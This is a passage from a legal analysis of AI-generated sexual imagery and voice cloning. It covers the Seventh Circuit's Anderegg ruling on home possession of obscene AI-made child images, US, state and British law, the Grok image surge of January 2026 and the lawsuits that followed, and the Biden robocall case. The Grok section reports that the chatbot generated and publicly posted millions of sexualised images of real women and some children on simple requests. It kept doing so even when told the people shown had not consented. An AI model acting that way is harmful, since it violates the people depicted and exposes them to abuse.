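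The Act also created a new obscenity offence, section 1466A of the federal criminal code. Its main branch covers "a visual depiction of any kind" that shows a minor in sexually explicit conduct and is obscene. Drawings and cartoons count, as does any "computer generated image or picture". Prosecutors do not have to prove that the minor exists, so they needed no amendment when image generators appeared two decades later. They probably charged Anderegg with this offence because he would have had a good defence under the rewritten definition.

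A second branch of the offence is riskier for prosecutors to use. It covers images that show certain sexual acts and lack serious value, even if they do not meet the other two parts of the obscenity test. A federal judge in Iowa held that branch invalid in 2008, and prosecutors did not use it against Anderegg.

The drafters worried less about synthetic pictures than about defendants who possessed photographs of real abuse and claimed that a computer had made them. *The PROTECT Act of 2003* (2003), the Senate Judiciary Committee's report on the bill, predicted that realistic computer-made images would remain "prohibitively expensive" for the foreseeable future, so nearly all such material would still show real children. Hall and Carpenter quote this prediction in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) and respond that computer-made images are now cheap and available to almost anyone online.

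### The case against Anderegg

In October 2023 Meta, Instagram's parent company, reported that a user had sent what looked like AI-generated CSAM to an account belonging to a minor. The report went to the CyberTipline, the US reporting service run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). Investigators traced the sender's account to Anderegg and searched his home and devices. According to a court filing reported by The Independent, the devices held more than 13,000 AI-generated images, many of them CSAM.

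Prosecutors charged Steven Anderegg with producing obscene images of minors, distributing them, transferring such material to a child under 16, and possessing at least one such image. The Seventh Circuit's *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) records that they conceded the images did not show an actual child and had no link to one. In early 2025 the trial judge, James Peterson, dismissed only the possession charge, and the government appealed. The other three charges were not part of the appeal and remain in place.

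Anderegg argued that the statute could not apply to his images because it covers only obscene images, and *Stanley* protects the possession of obscene images at home. He challenged the possession offence only as applied to him, so the judges had to rule only on the facts of his case.

The government first argued that *Stanley* did not apply because the statute requires a link with interstate commerce. Anderegg's computer had crossed state lines, and he had downloaded Stable Diffusion from the internet. The judges replied that the statute requires this link only because Congress needs a constitutional basis for making something a federal crime, and that the link has nothing to do with why the conduct is wrong. The film reels in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The prosecution had also admitted at the hearing that it would rely only on possession at home to prove this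 charge.

The government also argued that *Stanley* covered only pornography showing adults, citing a sentence in a 2008 Supreme Court decision. The judges thought this put too much weight on one phrase. According to the full opinion, reproduced in LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), *Stanley* depended on where the material was, not on what it showed.

### Four reasons to override the right

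The government could still argue that it had a compelling reason to override the right, a possibility mentioned in *Stanley* itself. It offered four reasons, but the judges found that the Supreme Court had already rejected all of them in 2002.

The first argument concerned grooming. Abusers show children sexual images to persuade them that the conduct is normal, and an artificial image may work as well as a photograph. The judges accepted that abusers do this, and thought that realistic AI images might be more dangerous than the cartoons and video games discussed in 2002. But the Supreme Court had held that the government cannot ban material simply because somebody might misuse it later. Prosecutors also have other charges for this conduct. They allege that Anderegg sent such images to a child, which the transfer charge against him would cover if proved.

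The government also argued that looking at the images makes sexual activity with children seem normal and so puts real children at risk. In 2002 the Supreme Court had asked for a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between the images and abuse. That invited better evidence, but the judges remarked that the government had merely repeated its old arguments. They looked at some of the research and found it inconclusive. A 2021 study by the US Sentencing Commission found that 43.9% of people convicted of possessing child pornography had engaged in aggravating conduct before or during the offence. This does not show that the pictures caused the conduct, and an earlier report by the same commission said that most research had found no such effect in people without other risk factors.

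The government next argued that banning possession of artificial images would also reduce demand for real ones. The Supreme Court had called a similar argument implausible, because producers who could sell a perfect substitute would have little reason to risk prison by abusing a child. The Court was guessing about a market that did not yet exist. Perfect substitutes are now available, so its guess is testable, but the government gave the judges no evidence about what had happened to the trade in real images.

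The last argument was about proof, and it is the one most affected by changes in technology. When nobody can tell an AI image from a photograph, someone who possesses photographs of real abuse can claim that they are artificial, and prosecutors may be unable to prove otherwise. Investigators may also spend months searching for a child who does not exist. The Supreme Court rejected the argument about proof in 2002 because the government may not suppress lawful speech in order to suppress unlawful speech.

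This answer probably doesn't fit obscene images quite as well. The 1996 ban covered material that people had a right to make, sell and own. For obscene images of imaginary children, the Constitution protects only possession at home, and a court could reasonably require a weaker justification for limiting that narrower right. The government pointed out that the new statute, unlike the old one, covered only obscenity. The judges replied that the government was still relying on justifications the Supreme Court had rejected, and left it to that Court to decide whether they had become stronger.

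The result of the five decisions is a set of rules that depends on both the picture and the conduct:

| Image | Keeping it at home | Distributing it |
|---|---|---|
| Shows a real child | Can be a crime (*Osborne*) | Can be a crime (*Ferber*) |
| Shows no real child and is obscene | Protected (*Stanley*, as applied in *Anderegg*) | Can be a crime |
| Shows no real child and is not obscene | Protected (*Free Speech Coalition*) | Protected (*Free Speech Coalition*) |

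### The judges' misgivings

All three judges joined the opinion. They wrote that they had "some misgivings" about applying a 2002 decision to today's image generators, but that lower courts must follow the Supreme Court "no matter how misguided" they think it is.

Judge Lee, who wrote the opinion, also wrote a concurrence, joined by Judge Kolar, asking the Supreme Court for further guidance if a suitable case arises. In 2002, Justice O'Connor had warned that technology would soon make the laws on real abuse images all but impossible to enforce. Justice Thomas thought that if this happened, the government might have a compelling interest in regulating a narrow category of otherwise lawful images. Lee suggested that this might now have happened, citing testimony from NCMEC about the burden on investigators and a warning that abusers can disguise photographs of real children as computer-generated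 ones.

In the concurrence, Lee also raised a point that the government had not made. Researchers have found hundreds of abuse images in a major dataset used to train image generators. Lee reasoned that demand for AI-made images might therefore increase demand for real ones to train on, which would bring the case closer to *Osborne*. PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally Protected*, a statement by a child-protection group, similarly objects that AI-generated material "is not created in a vacuum".

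The market part of this argument is weak on current evidence. Developers generally collect training pictures in bulk from the web, so finding abuse images in a dataset doesn't show that anyone paid for new ones. The link to *Ferber* is stronger, because a child whose abuse was recorded suffers again when the recording circulates, and training a model on it is arguably another form of circulation. A prosecutor would still have to connect the defendant's images to that child, and according to the concurrence itself, the court record in Anderegg's case was too limited to settle any of this.

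### What prosecutors can still charge

The ruling leaves Anderegg facing the more serious charges. Producing or distributing these images carries a mandatory minimum of five years in prison and a maximum of twenty. Possessing them has no mandatory minimum for a first offender, although the maximum rises from ten years to twenty when the images show children who have not reached puberty, as prosecutors allege here. According to The Independent, Anderegg had argued for a right to produce obscene material at home as well as to possess it. Peterson did not dismiss the production charge, and it was not before the Seventh Circuit, so Anderegg could raise the argument again if a jury convicts him.

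*Anderegg* matters more in cases with less evidence. Suppose the police search a man's house in Indiana and find a laptop holding obscene AI-generated pictures of imaginary children. Prosecutors can charge him with production if records show that he made the pictures there, or with receipt, which has the same penalties, if records show that he downloaded them. If nothing shows how the pictures got there, possession is the only charge left, and after *Anderegg* it will probably fail. The TAKE IT DOWN Act doesn't help prosecutors here, because it protects only identifiable people. The man's defense would be weaker if he kept the pictures on an office computer, because the right in *Stanley* is limited to the home. How that right applies to a phone in his pocket or to files on a company's server is an open question.

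Eddie Seaton, of Arkansas, had three anime images on his computer, along with deleted files containing images of real abuse. A jury convicted him of receiving the anime images, under section 1466A, and of possessing the others. He argued that the section could not apply to cartoons of children who did not exist. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025), the Eighth Circuit rejected this argument in a few lines, holding that the First Amendment does not protect obscene images "regardless of whether the images depict real or fictional children".

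The two decisions are compatible, although that sentence seems to contradict *Anderegg*. Seaton was convicted of receipt, and the Supreme Court has never extended *Stanley* to acquiring obscene material. The Eighth Circuit did not discuss *Stanley*, but it cited its own 2019 decision in *United States v. Buie*, which rejected a claim that the possession offence was invalid in every application. *Anderegg* is consistent with *Buie* because it concerns only one application. A court would directly contradict *Anderegg* only if it considered *Stanley* and still upheld a conviction for mere possession at home.

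Seaton asked the Supreme Court to hear his case in March 2026. In *Waiver*, Solicitor General D. John Sauer (2026) told the Court that he would not respond unless the justices asked him to. The petition was always unlikely to produce guidance on AI, because Seaton's lawyers, Hall and Carpenter, stressed that nobody could mistake the cartoons for real children and argued that courts should treat cartoons differently from AI-made pornography.

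*Anderegg* would be a better case for the purpose. The AI litigation blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, in *7th Circuit affirms First Amendment bars criminal count* (2026), predicted that the case would likely reach the Supreme Court. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, argued that the ruling shows that the justices need to clarify the law. The ordinary deadline for a petition was 23 November, 90 days after the decision, although the government can obtain extensions. By early December there was no public report of a petition or of a request for the Seventh Circuit to rehear the case.

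### State laws

Many states have amended their laws since image generators became common, and by July 2026 at least 36 had a law on explicit deepfakes of children. These laws are fairly safe from constitutional challenge where they cover pictures of identifiable children, because of the distinction the Supreme Court drew for morphed images, but they are more vulnerable where they cover children who do not exist.

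California's legislators considered the constitutional limit when they wrote their amendment. The stated purpose of Assembly Bill 1831 was to prohibit artificial images of child sexual abuse "that are obscene" (quoted in Oswalt, 2025). The obscenity requirement should protect the law from a repeat of *Free Speech Coalition* when someone distributes such images, but it does not protect the law from a challenge under *Stanley* when someone keeps them at home. If a state left out the requirement, defendants could challenge its ban on distribution as well.

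Texas went further in 2025 and made it a crime to possess obscene material that appears to show a child, whether it is a photograph, a cartoon or AI output. WBAP's *First Amendment Protects At-Home Possession Of AI Child Sex Abuse Images* (2026) says *Anderegg* could set up a constitutional test of Texas law. The ruling has also worried at least one advocate in Missouri, according to a local television report on its possible effect on investigations there (Hayes, *A court's ruling on AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, 2026).

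Texas and Missouri do not have to follow the Seventh Circuit. They belong to other federal circuits, and state courts decide for themselves how the federal Constitution applies until the Supreme Court settles the point. But they do have to follow *Stanley* and *Free Speech Coalition*, and defence lawyers can now cite the Seventh Circuit's 24-page explanation of what those decisions require.

Some states simply had no law that clearly covered AI-made child pornography. Oswalt wrote in October 2025 that Ohio was one of them. That year its legislature had added "fabricated" sexual images to the state's law on nonconsensual pornography, but only images of people over 18. The images of children were still illegal under federal law, but local prosecutors had no state charge to bring.

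### The number of reports

People usually cite CyberTipline figures as evidence that the problem is growing. According to NAAG's *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences* (2026), about 4,700 of the roughly 36.2 million reports the CyberTipline received in 2023 concerned generative AI. NCMEC counted about 67,000 AI-related reports in 2024 and more than a million in 2025.

The last figure is misleading on its own. Most of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found known abuse images in data collected for training AI models. These images show real children and may have circulated for years. The category also includes failed attempts to generate an image and altered photographs of real children. Nobody has published a reliable count of images like those in Anderegg's case. Their makers can run the software on their own computers, where no company sees the results, so the true number could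 be much higher than any count of reports suggests.

There were fourteen times as many reports in 2024 as in 2023, far more than better detection alone would be likely to produce. An investigator who receives a report has to establish whether there is a child to rescue before anyone can say which legal category the picture belongs to.

### British law

In 1994 the British Parliament amended the Protection of Children Act 1978, which forbids making or distributing indecent photographs of children, to include "pseudo-photographs", which are images made by computer graphics or in any other way that appear to be photographs. If the main impression the image gives is that the person shown is a child, the law treats it as showing a child, and prosecutors do not have to prove that the child exists. The image only has to be indecent, which is a lower standard than the American one of obscenity.

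Possession is a separate offence under the Criminal Justice Act 1988, even in a private home, and carries a maximum sentence of five years. Having a legitimate reason to possess the image is a defence, meant for people such as investigators. On the facts alleged in Wisconsin, a British prosecutor could charge possession without facing the arguments the Seventh Circuit had to consider.

The definition covers only images that look like photographs. In 2000 the High Court held that an item made of parts of two photographs, visibly taped together, was not a pseudo-photograph because it did not look like a single photograph. Cartoons and drawings were outside the law for the same reason until 2009, when Parliament made it an offence to possess certain non-photographic pornographic images of children. These limits matter little for AI images, which are usually a concern because they look real.

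The main reason for the difference is constitutional. The European Convention on Human Rights protects free expression and private life in Britain, but it allows restrictions that are necessary to prevent crime or protect morals and the rights of others. If a British court found the 1994 amendment incompatible with the Convention, it could only declare so, and the offence would stay in force until Parliament changed it. Parliament could also target the software used to make the images. In February 2025 the government introduced a bill to make it a crime to possess an AI tool designed to generate them.

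## Chatbots that make sexual images on request: Grok in January 2026

On 2 January 2026 a woman in South Carolina posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on the social network X. The next day she found that the chatbot Grok had altered it and posted the result publicly, according to court filings described in KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026). She is now suing over the altered image, which she calls a sexual deepfake. Patrick Carey had to edit and upload his pictures himself, but a user on X only had to type something like "Remove her clothes", and a company's software made and published the picture. Most deepfake laws punish the person who shares an image, and it was unclear whether that person was the user, the company or both.

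### What Grok produced

Grok is made by xAI, which Elon Musk controls and which also owns X. Musk merged xAI into his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026, and xAI became SpaceXAI in July. From December 2024, paying subscribers could tag Grok's account on X, ask it to edit a picture and receive the result as a public reply. A year later X opened image generation to all its users.

Demand surged on 31 December 2025, when Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, compared with about 312,000 in the nine days before, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) in The New York Times. The newspaper ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, one to find pictures of women and the other to judge whether they were sexual, and people checked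 a selection by hand. It estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that researches online abuse, also included men and children. It classed 12,995 of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualised, which scales up to about three million in total, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which the group estimated a total of more than 23,000. This estimate is less precise because it rests on so few images, and sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

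Neither figure is a count of crimes. The Center counted people in swimwear as well as underwear, and nobody could tell from the images who had consented. Even if only one in a hundred of those three million pictures was illegal, Grok produced 30,000 illegal pictures in eleven days. By comparison, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites devoted to sexual deepfakes, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

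On 8 January, X limited image generation through the Grok account to paying users. About a week later, it announced that the account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing. The second change relied partly on blocking by location, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), and on 15 January people could reportedly still make swimwear pictures of real people in Britain, France and Belgium. Conger and colleagues found that the account then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not apply to Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual pictures in private. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) reports that Reuters found Grok still sexualising people even when users told it that those people had not consented.

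### Making a deepfake in Britain

When the surge began, English law already prohibited sharing a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent and making an indecent image of a child, but it did not yet prohibit making a sexual deepfake of an adult. Parliament had created that offence in June 2025, in section 138 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, but the section had no effect until a minister signed regulations to start it. A member of the House of Lords asked about the delay on 5 January. Levitt (2026) answered for the government in *Intimate Image Abuse* that ministers bring in criminal provisions this way to allow time to manage their impacts.

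Davies-Jones (2026), in *Commencement of offences relating to the creation of deepfake intimate images*, told a parliamentary committee on 15 January that she had signed the regulations bringing the creation offence into force that day. The offence took effect on 6 February, so a man who used Grok's app in January to digitally undress a colleague, and showed nobody the result, did not commit it. He was at greater legal risk if he made the request publicly on X, because he knew that Grok would post the picture in reply, and a prosecutor could argue that he had shared it.

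To prove the new offence, prosecutors must show that the defendant intentionally created a "purported intimate image" of an adult who did not consent, and did not reasonably believe that the person consented. The image must look like a photograph or film, but it can be either an altered photograph or a picture generated from a typed description, so the definition avoids the problem in Virginia's law. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the defendant intended to harm anyone or to share the picture. The maximum sentence is currently six months in prison.

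Many of Grok's pictures would still be legal. The law covers a picture only if the person appears to be in "an intimate state", which it defines mainly by sexual acts and exposed body parts. A picture of someone in a leotard probably falls outside that definition, and a picture of someone in a bikini could be argued either way.

Section 138 also made it a crime to request such an image, even if nobody produces it. The request must either go to a "person or persons" or be available to people generally, which suggests the drafters expected a human to make the image. A public post that tags Grok meets the second condition. A prompt typed into Grok's app may meet neither, unless a court treats it as a request to xAI. If Grok makes the image, prosecutors can probably charge the user with creating it, but if Grok refuses, the user may have committed no offence.

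### Chatbots under the Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act 2023 regulates companies rather than individual users. It requires social networks, among others, to assess the risk that people will encounter illegal content on their services and to take proportionate steps to prevent it. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later.

The Act applied to pictures that Grok posted on X, because users share content with each other there. It mostly did not apply to the same pictures on Grok's own website. On 3 February Ofcom (2026) explained that the Act does not regulate a chatbot if people can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography. A chatbot that can generate pornography must check users' ages, but its provider has no duty to stop users from making illegal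 images that they cannot share through the service. Ofcom therefore said that it could not investigate the standalone version of Grok for creating illegal images.

The government promised in February to close this loophole. The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April, lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act to illegal AI-generated content. According to Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026), this power covers any internet service that can produce such content. But it imposes no duties on chatbot companies until ministers make regulations. The power is also unusually broad. The proposal quoted in Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* would let ministers amend any provision of the Online Safety Act for this purpose.

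In March the House of Lords had voted for a more direct approach, which was to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content. The government preferred to regulate chatbots through the Online Safety Act, as RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) explains. The 2026 Act also provides for a 48-hour removal duty similar to the American one, but British platforms will have to stop people from uploading the images again, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026).

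Ofcom had made no finding against X by mid-October, nine months after opening its investigation. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records that some accounts without age verification could see pornography that X was supposed to hide from them. X fixed this, and on 14 October Ofcom set aside the child-protection part of the case, without a ruling, to concentrate on illegal content. It planned another update before the end of the year. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom does not have to decide who created each picture, because X's duties cover illegal content on its service whoever made it.

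### Supplying a nudification tool

In January it was also legal in Britain to supply software for undressing people in photographs. The government had originally planned to make individuals criminally responsible for the pictures but not to outlaw the AI tools, according to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026). *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) traces the ban on nudification tools to an amendment by Baroness Bertin and to the strategy on violence against women and girls that the government published in December 2025, before the surge on X.

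Since 29 June, section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has made it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for use as a generator of purported intimate images. A thing can be a program or an online service. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that the defendant was supplying it for that use. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, and directors who consented to or connived in the offence are also guilty.

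An app advertised as able to undress anyone would plainly meet this test. Grok is a harder case because people also use it to write code and answer questions, and xAI would argue that it supplies Grok for those purposes. A prosecutor could reply that the circumstances include what users were visibly doing with the image editor. That reply would have been strong in the first week of January, when millions of the pictures were appearing on the company's own network, but it becomes weaker as Grok refuses more requests for such pictures.

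A company also has a defence if it can prove that it took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the tool without the consent of those shown. Limiting the feature to paying customers would almost certainly not be enough. Filters that block most requests to undress people might be enough, although a jury would want to know why they still let some through. Prosecutors do not have to prove that anyone at the company knew about a particular picture, which matters because a chatbot can produce millions of images that no employee sees.

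### The European Union and South Korea

The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January. RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* explains that the EU's Digital Services Act requires X to assess and reduce systemic risks, including the spread of illegal content. These duties resemble the British ones and fit Grok's public account better than its private app. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover. South Korea had already gone further than Britain in punishing users. In 2024, after a wave of deepfakes of schoolgirls and teachers, it made possessing or watching a sexual deepfake a crime, with a maximum sentence of three years. In January 2026 its media regulator asked X for a plan to protect minors from sexual content made with Grok.

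### The American lawsuits

When the woman in South Carolina reported her picture to X, the TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal duty had not yet taken effect. She and other victims turned to tort law.

Ashley St. Clair, a political influencer and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in a New York state court on 15 January. She alleged that Grok had made sexual images of her, including some from photographs taken when she was a child. Her claims include infliction of emotional distress and public nuisance. She also argues that Grok is "unreasonably dangerous as designed", a product liability claim that depends on whether a chatbot counts as a product.

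A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as blocking a road or polluting a river. St. Clair's lawyer, Carrie Goldberg, chose this claim because a court that accepts it can order the defendant to stop the harm, according to Ars Technica's *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue*. Damages would compensate St. Clair but would not force xAI to change Grok for anyone else. The claim may be hard to win because xAI can argue that the pictures injured particular people rather than the public as a whole.

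Nearly all the litigation so far has been about where to hold the trial. On the day St. Clair sued, xAI moved her case to federal court and filed its own suit against her in Texas, where its terms of service require users to bring claims. Ars Technica reports that the company relied on terms it had updated the day after she notified it. St. Clair told Fortune (2026) that the terms were irrelevant because she was suing over pictures other people had made of her, not over her own use of X.

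The New York judge denied her an emergency order in January and later decided to send the case to Texas. In July he refused to delay the transfer while she asked an appeals court to intervene, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026). In August xAI was still asking the Texas court to let its own suit against her continue, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*.

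The woman in South Carolina is one of four people who have brought a proposed class action in San José, California, under pseudonyms. Three of them used X, but the fourth apparently did not. She alleges that her father used Grok to alter images of her as a minor so that the two of them appeared to have just had sex. She learned of the pictures after the police arrested him. They never appeared on X, so the restrictions on its public feed could not have prevented them.

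xAI asked the California judge, Casey Pitts, to send this case to Texas as well, because the three users had clicked "Got it" on a notice about new terms. It also wanted to pause the suit during related criminal proceedings. Pitts refused both requests on 28 September, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. That ruling lets the case continue but does not decide whether xAI is liable.

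### Who made the picture

X says publicly that the user is responsible. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes X's Safety account warning that people who prompt Grok to make illegal content "will suffer the same consequences" as others who break the law on the site. In July xAI acted on this position by suing a user over abuse images, while victims were suing xAI over the same problem, according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026).

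There is a reasonable argument for this. The user chooses the victim, supplies or selects her photograph, and decides that she should appear naked, while nobody at xAI has heard of her. If Carey had used Photoshop, few people would call Adobe the author of his pictures. The user is also usually the only person who intended that particular image to exist, and most criminal offences require that kind of intent.

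But a Photoshop user has to make the fake, while a Grok user only types a few words. The software then generates the body, fits it to the woman's face and, on X, publishes the picture from the company's own account. xAI also decides which requests Grok will carry out, and the number of images fell sharply when it restricted those requests. According to a statement quoted by Taylor Wessing, "adversarial hacking of Grok prompts" was to blame for unexpected results. That might describe tricking the software with a disguised request, but Grok followed the ordinary instruction "Remove her clothes".

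Section 230 protects xAI only from liability for content that someone else provided, so it matters who created the images. St. Clair argues in her complaint that whatever Grok generates and publishes is "xAI's own creation", according to The Verge. No reported ruling in any of the Grok image cases addresses this point. xAI's best argument is that Grok is a neutral tool, like the text box on Roommates.com, and that the user's request makes a picture unlawful. But Roommates.com users wrote the discriminatory sentences themselves, whereas a Grok user uploads a lawful photograph and Grok adds the naked body that makes the result unlawful.

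The wording of Section 230 also helps the victims. It defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the content. Even if the user was also an author, xAI has to show that its own contribution was too small to count, which is hard to believe when the user contributed one sentence. xAI and the user probably both count as creators of the picture, so Section 230 would not protect the company.

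Criminal charges against xAI would still be difficult because the TAKE IT DOWN Act punishes only knowing publication. By the first week of January xAI surely knew in general what users were doing, but a court might require knowledge of the particular picture. The victims' civil claims look more promising, partly because negligence and product liability do not require that knowledge. A class action filed in August also alleges that xAI trains Grok on abusive images Grok itself made, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. If that is true, it will be harder for xAI to present the pictures as purely its users' work.

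Minnesota's ban on nudification technology makes the company that provides it liable, which avoids the question of authorship. xAI sued to block the law in July 2026. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) reports that the court asked why the company had waited three months if the matter was so urgent. The article also argues that the law has real problems and is not narrowly tailored. On 4 September, federal judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law, even though the Justice Department had supported xAI, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026).

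## Faked voices: the Biden robocall and the Pikesville recording

Laws on intimate images and child abuse material do not apply to recordings that fake a person's speech. Two such recordings appeared in January 2024. New Hampshire voters received phone calls imitating President Biden's voice, and people in Baltimore County, Maryland, heard what sounded like a high-school principal disparaging Black students and Jews. Within weeks of the calls, federal officials announced that a 1991 statute covered AI voices on the telephone. Maryland had no law on AI impersonation that covered the principal's case until October 2026.

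### The calls in Biden's voice

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, a telemarketing company placed 9,581 calls to likely Democratic voters. An imitation of Biden's voice told them to "save your vote for the November election" and warned that voting on Tuesday would only help Donald Trump. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had written the script and included "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's. An acquaintance made the recording for $150 with software from the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs.

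The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone services, investigated the calls. According to its *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Kramer wanted the calls to display a local number because people are more likely to answer one, and he found one in public campaign-finance filings. It belonged to a former chair of the state Democratic Party who was urging voters to write in Biden's name in the same primary. Kramer admitted arranging the calls and said he wanted to highlight the need for AI rules.

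### "Artificial or prerecorded voice"

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 forbids calls to homes and mobile phones that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" without the prior consent of the person called, unless an exception applies. Congress did not define "artificial" or "prerecorded". It was concerned with the nuisance of robocalls, whatever their content, so the Act applies whether or not the message is true.

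On 8 February 2024 the FCC ruled that the Telephone Consumer Protection Act's restrictions on calls using an "artificial or prerecorded voice" cover AI-generated voices. *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) reasons that a cloned voice is artificial "because a person is not speaking", whether the software invents the voice or copies a real one. If an AI system plays recorded clips, the call uses a prerecorded voice. Companies had already tried to avoid the Act by having a live employee choose which clip to play, but the FCC ruled in 2020 that the Act still covered those calls. In 2024 it also ruled out an exception for AI systems said to do the job of a live agent.

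The FCC could move this fast because it had nearly finished the work before Kramer's calls. It had opened an inquiry in November 2023 and suggested that voice cloning appeared to fall under the Act. Twenty-six state attorneys general endorsed that reading on 16 January, five days before the calls, and no commenter opposed it. A federal appeals court had also written in 2023 that an artificial voice includes one "originated by artificial intelligence". The ruling needed only a vote of the FCC's own members and took effect the day it came out.

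*FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), a note by the law firm Wiley, points out that AI robocalls remain legal under the same restrictions as other artificial or prerecorded calls. Many headlines wrongly reported that the FCC had made them illegal. A company can still use a cloned voice to call people who have consented, and FCC rules let political callers make a few recorded calls to landlines without asking first.

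The Act would have covered Kramer's message even without the ruling, because the message was a recording and so counted as "prerecorded" whether the voice came from software or a human impressionist. The ruling matters more for systems that hold live conversations, where there may be no recording.

Courts can also disagree with an agency's ruling more freely than with a statute. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), a dispute over faxed advertisements, the Supreme Court held that the FCC's reading of the 1991 Act does not bind trial judges in civil suits. A judge could now decide that a cloned voice is not "artificial", although the ordinary meaning of the word makes that unlikely.

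### The fines

In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million for the false caller ID, not for the cloned voice. When the FCC proposed the penalties, the law firm Cooley (2024) noted that they concerned caller ID. The Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009 forbids knowingly transmitting misleading caller ID information with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. A violation does not depend on the content of the call, so Kramer would have risked the same fine if he had read the script in his own voice with the same spoofed number. However, the FCC observed that a cloned voice may help to prove the caller's intent.

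Lingo Telecom, which put many of the calls onto the telephone network, settled with the FCC for $1 million. According to Inside Global Tech (2024), the FCC did not accuse Lingo or Kramer of breaking the restrictions in the 1991 Act.

Kramer never responded substantively to the proposed fine. Engadget's *FCC fines political consultant $6 million for deepfake robocalls* reports that he had 30 days to pay before the Justice Department took over collection. He said in June 2025 that he would not pay. Officials maintained that he still owed the money, according to WMUR's *Man found not guilty on all charges at trial over AI robocalls* (2025). No payment has been publicly reported since.

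Private litigants had more success. The League of Women Voters, a group that promotes voting, and several voters sued Kramer, Lingo and two companies that helped send the calls. They relied partly on the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which forbids intimidating voters. According to the League, the two calling companies acknowledged in a consent judgment that the message "had the potential to intimidate voters". Lingo also settled, and the case ended with a court order against Kramer.

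### Why the jury acquitted Kramer

New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression, a felony, and for impersonating a candidate. A jury in Belknap County acquitted him of every charge in June 2025, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). He had admitted what he did, so the trial was largely about whether it fit the legal definitions of the offences.

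The suppression law forbids using deceptive or misleading information to deter someone from voting. Prosecutors said the message suggested that people who voted in the primary could not vote in November, according to *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer, 2025). That claim would be false, and it is a natural reading of "save your vote", but the words could also be read as bad tactical advice, which is not a crime. Kramer's lawyers mainly argued that there was no real election to suppress. The Democratic National Committee had given South Carolina the year's first primary and did not recognise New Hampshire's vote.

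The impersonation charges required the person impersonated to be a candidate. Biden had not entered the New Hampshire primary and was not on the ballot, so his supporters had to write in his name. The recording also never gave his name. An impostor using his own voice would have had to say "This is Joe Biden", but Kramer's script could leave that out because listeners recognised the voice. Kramer's lawyers could therefore argue that he had not claimed to be anyone.

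It is unclear which defense argument persuaded the jury, because juries do not give reasons and prosecutors cannot appeal an acquittal. The verdict sets no precedent and does not establish that AI voices fall outside New Hampshire's election law. A defendant who cloned the voice of a candidate on the ballot and gave voters the wrong polling date would have had a much weaker defense.

New Hampshire has since made it a crime to use a deepfake of an identifiable person to harass, defame or embarrass them, among other purposes. The law took effect in January 2025, so it could not apply to calls made a year earlier.

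### Was the old law enough?

Some people see the robocall as proof that existing law can handle AI. FCC commissioner Geoffrey Starks asked, "What is voice cloning, if not the use of an artificial voice?" On this reading, statutes from 1965, 1991 and 2009 all applied without amendment. The FCC identified Kramer within weeks and fined him within nine months, and a court order followed. The drafters of the 1991 Act had described the call by its effect on the person who answers, so the wording still applied when the technology changed.

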